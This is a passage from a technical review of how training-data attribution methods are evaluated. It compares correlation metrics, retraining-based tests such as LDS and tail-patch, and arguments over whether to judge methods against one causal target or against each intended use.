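Suppose two methods have a $\tau$ of 0.6 on half the queries and −0.6 on the other half. Their average $\tau$ is zero, but the pairwise accuracy is 0.8 on every query. This could explain why the curvature-corrected gradients had a negligible correlation with other gradient methods over whole rankings, yet predicted well how those methods ordered pairs. A method that reverses the order on some queries would be a poor substitute unless the user knew which queries those were.

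The hypothesis is weakest for methods from different families, which is the case it has to explain. An accuracy below 0.65 corresponds to an average $|\tau|$ below about 0.3, so these methods also agree little on how to order pairs. Random pairs also reveal almost nothing about the top of the ranking, which matters most in most applications, because only about 2% of random pairs from 1,000 documents include any of the top ten.

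A simpler explanation is that two methods can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. If each has a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects and their errors are unrelated, their correlation with each other is only $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. Methods A and B are a more extreme case, since their scores have rank correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 with the true effects but −0.4 with each other. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence for Schoenegger and Roth's conclusion that each family captures a distinct kind of influence.

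One could test this explanation by putting two methods' scores on the same scale and averaging them. If each method's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects and their errors are unrelated, the averaged scores should have a correlation of about 0.53. If their errors are the same, averaging should not improve the correlation. Schoenegger and Roth also propose combining methods from different families, but their aim is to cover different kinds of influence.

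Redundant data is another possible explanation. If a model can learn the same thing from many photographs, two methods can choose different photographs whose removal takes away about the same amount of information. Retraining the model without each set, and then without both, would show whether this is happening. If the sets are redundant with each other, removing both should harm the model much more than the sum of the two separate effects.

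### What each kind of test measures

The table sets out the main kinds of test. Costs are typical of the experiments described so far and do not include computing the attribution scores:

| Test | Question it answers | Scores that matter most | What can mislead it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDS | Do the scores predict outputs after training on random subsets? | All, including many weak ones | Training noise, interactions, one extreme score | About 500 runs, shared by all methods and queries |
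| Leave-one-out | Do the scores predict the effect of removing one example? | Those of the removed examples | Training noise | One run per example and seed |
| Top removal | Does the output change without the highest-ranked examples? | The top $k$ | Shared labels or topics, near-duplicates | Up to 1,800 runs per method for 100 queries |
| Tail-patch | Does one more training step on the top examples make the answer likelier? | Usually the top ten | Text that favours an answer everywhere, facts already learned | One step per top-ranked example |
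| Planted facts and backdoors | Does the method find the examples that taught the behaviour? | The top $N$ | Word overlap, several examples with the same effect | One fine-tuned model for all methods, plus controls |
| Flipped labels | Do mislabelled examples have high self-influence? | Each example's score for itself | High loss alone | One model |
| Randomisation | Do the scores depend on the trained weights? | All | Random scores pass | No extra training |
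| Identical class | Does the top example share the predicted class? | The top one | Methods that simply match labels | No extra training |
| Selection and filtering | Does acting on the scores improve the model? | Those near the cut-off | Selection rules, text quality, similarity to the test data | A few runs per method |
| Manipulation | How much can someone gain by changing the data or the training? | Those that decide payments | Weak attacks make a method look safe | At least one retraining per attack |

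The LDS takes more compute than the tail-patch score, so researchers use it mainly on small models and use the tail-patch score on much larger ones. This also makes results harder to compare. When a method ranks high on the LDS in one paper and low on the tail-patch score in another, the two papers have usually tested it on models of different sizes.

Tests can also agree, as the LDS and the tail-patch score mostly did on GPT-2 small. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that methods that rank all the examples well tend to rank the top ones well too. Method B is a counterexample, but the pattern may hold for gradient-based methods whose errors are spread evenly over the ranking.

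### One causal target, or a test for each use

Some researchers hold that methods should be judged against one causal target. Ilyas and Engstrom define the goal of attribution as predicting how a model would behave if trained on different data. Removing a document, filtering out unsafe text and choosing a better training set are all changes to the data, so a method that predicted the result of any change would serve all three uses. On this view, the table of Methods A and B shows only that both are inaccurate, because a method that returned the true effects would rank first on every row. Vary and colleagues also judge methods by how well they predict the outputs of retrained models.

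This argument is convincing when effects are additive. When they aren't, a single list of scores can't predict the effect of every change, as the example of the two redundant documents shows. Researchers then have to decide which changes matter, how many examples to remove, and whether to keep the same random seed, based on what the scores are for.

Others prefer to judge methods by how well they serve their intended use. *DATE-LM* argues that retraining tests take too much compute for large language models and don't fully measure a method's usefulness in a particular application. Yu and colleagues add that leave-one-out targets are noisy, so matching them more closely doesn't necessarily improve retrieval of the documents from which a model learned a fact.

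*Concept-TRAK* (2025) raises a more specific objection. It looks for the training pictures that taught an image generator a concept, such as eyeglasses, and argues that the LDS is unsuitable when more than half of the pictures show the concept, because many would remain after the most influential half had been removed. This argument applies to a test that removes the top-ranked pictures, whereas the standard LDS uses random subsets. Random subsets have a related problem, because the number of pictures showing the concept barely changes from one subset to another. If 15,000 of 30,000 portraits show a concept, a random half will contain about 7,500 of them, typically give or take 43. That variation is less than 1%, so training noise could easily hide its effect. *Concept-TRAK* also estimates that training one basic text-to-image model takes about eight GPU-days, which comes to 512 for the 64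 models that an LDS test might need.

The alternative to retraining is to check whether the top-ranked pictures show the concept. This takes far less compute, but a search for similar pictures could pass the check without using any information about training, just as BM25 can find a planted fact. The check may be enough for a developer who only wants to find such pictures, but a claim that the pictures caused an output still needs a retraining test.
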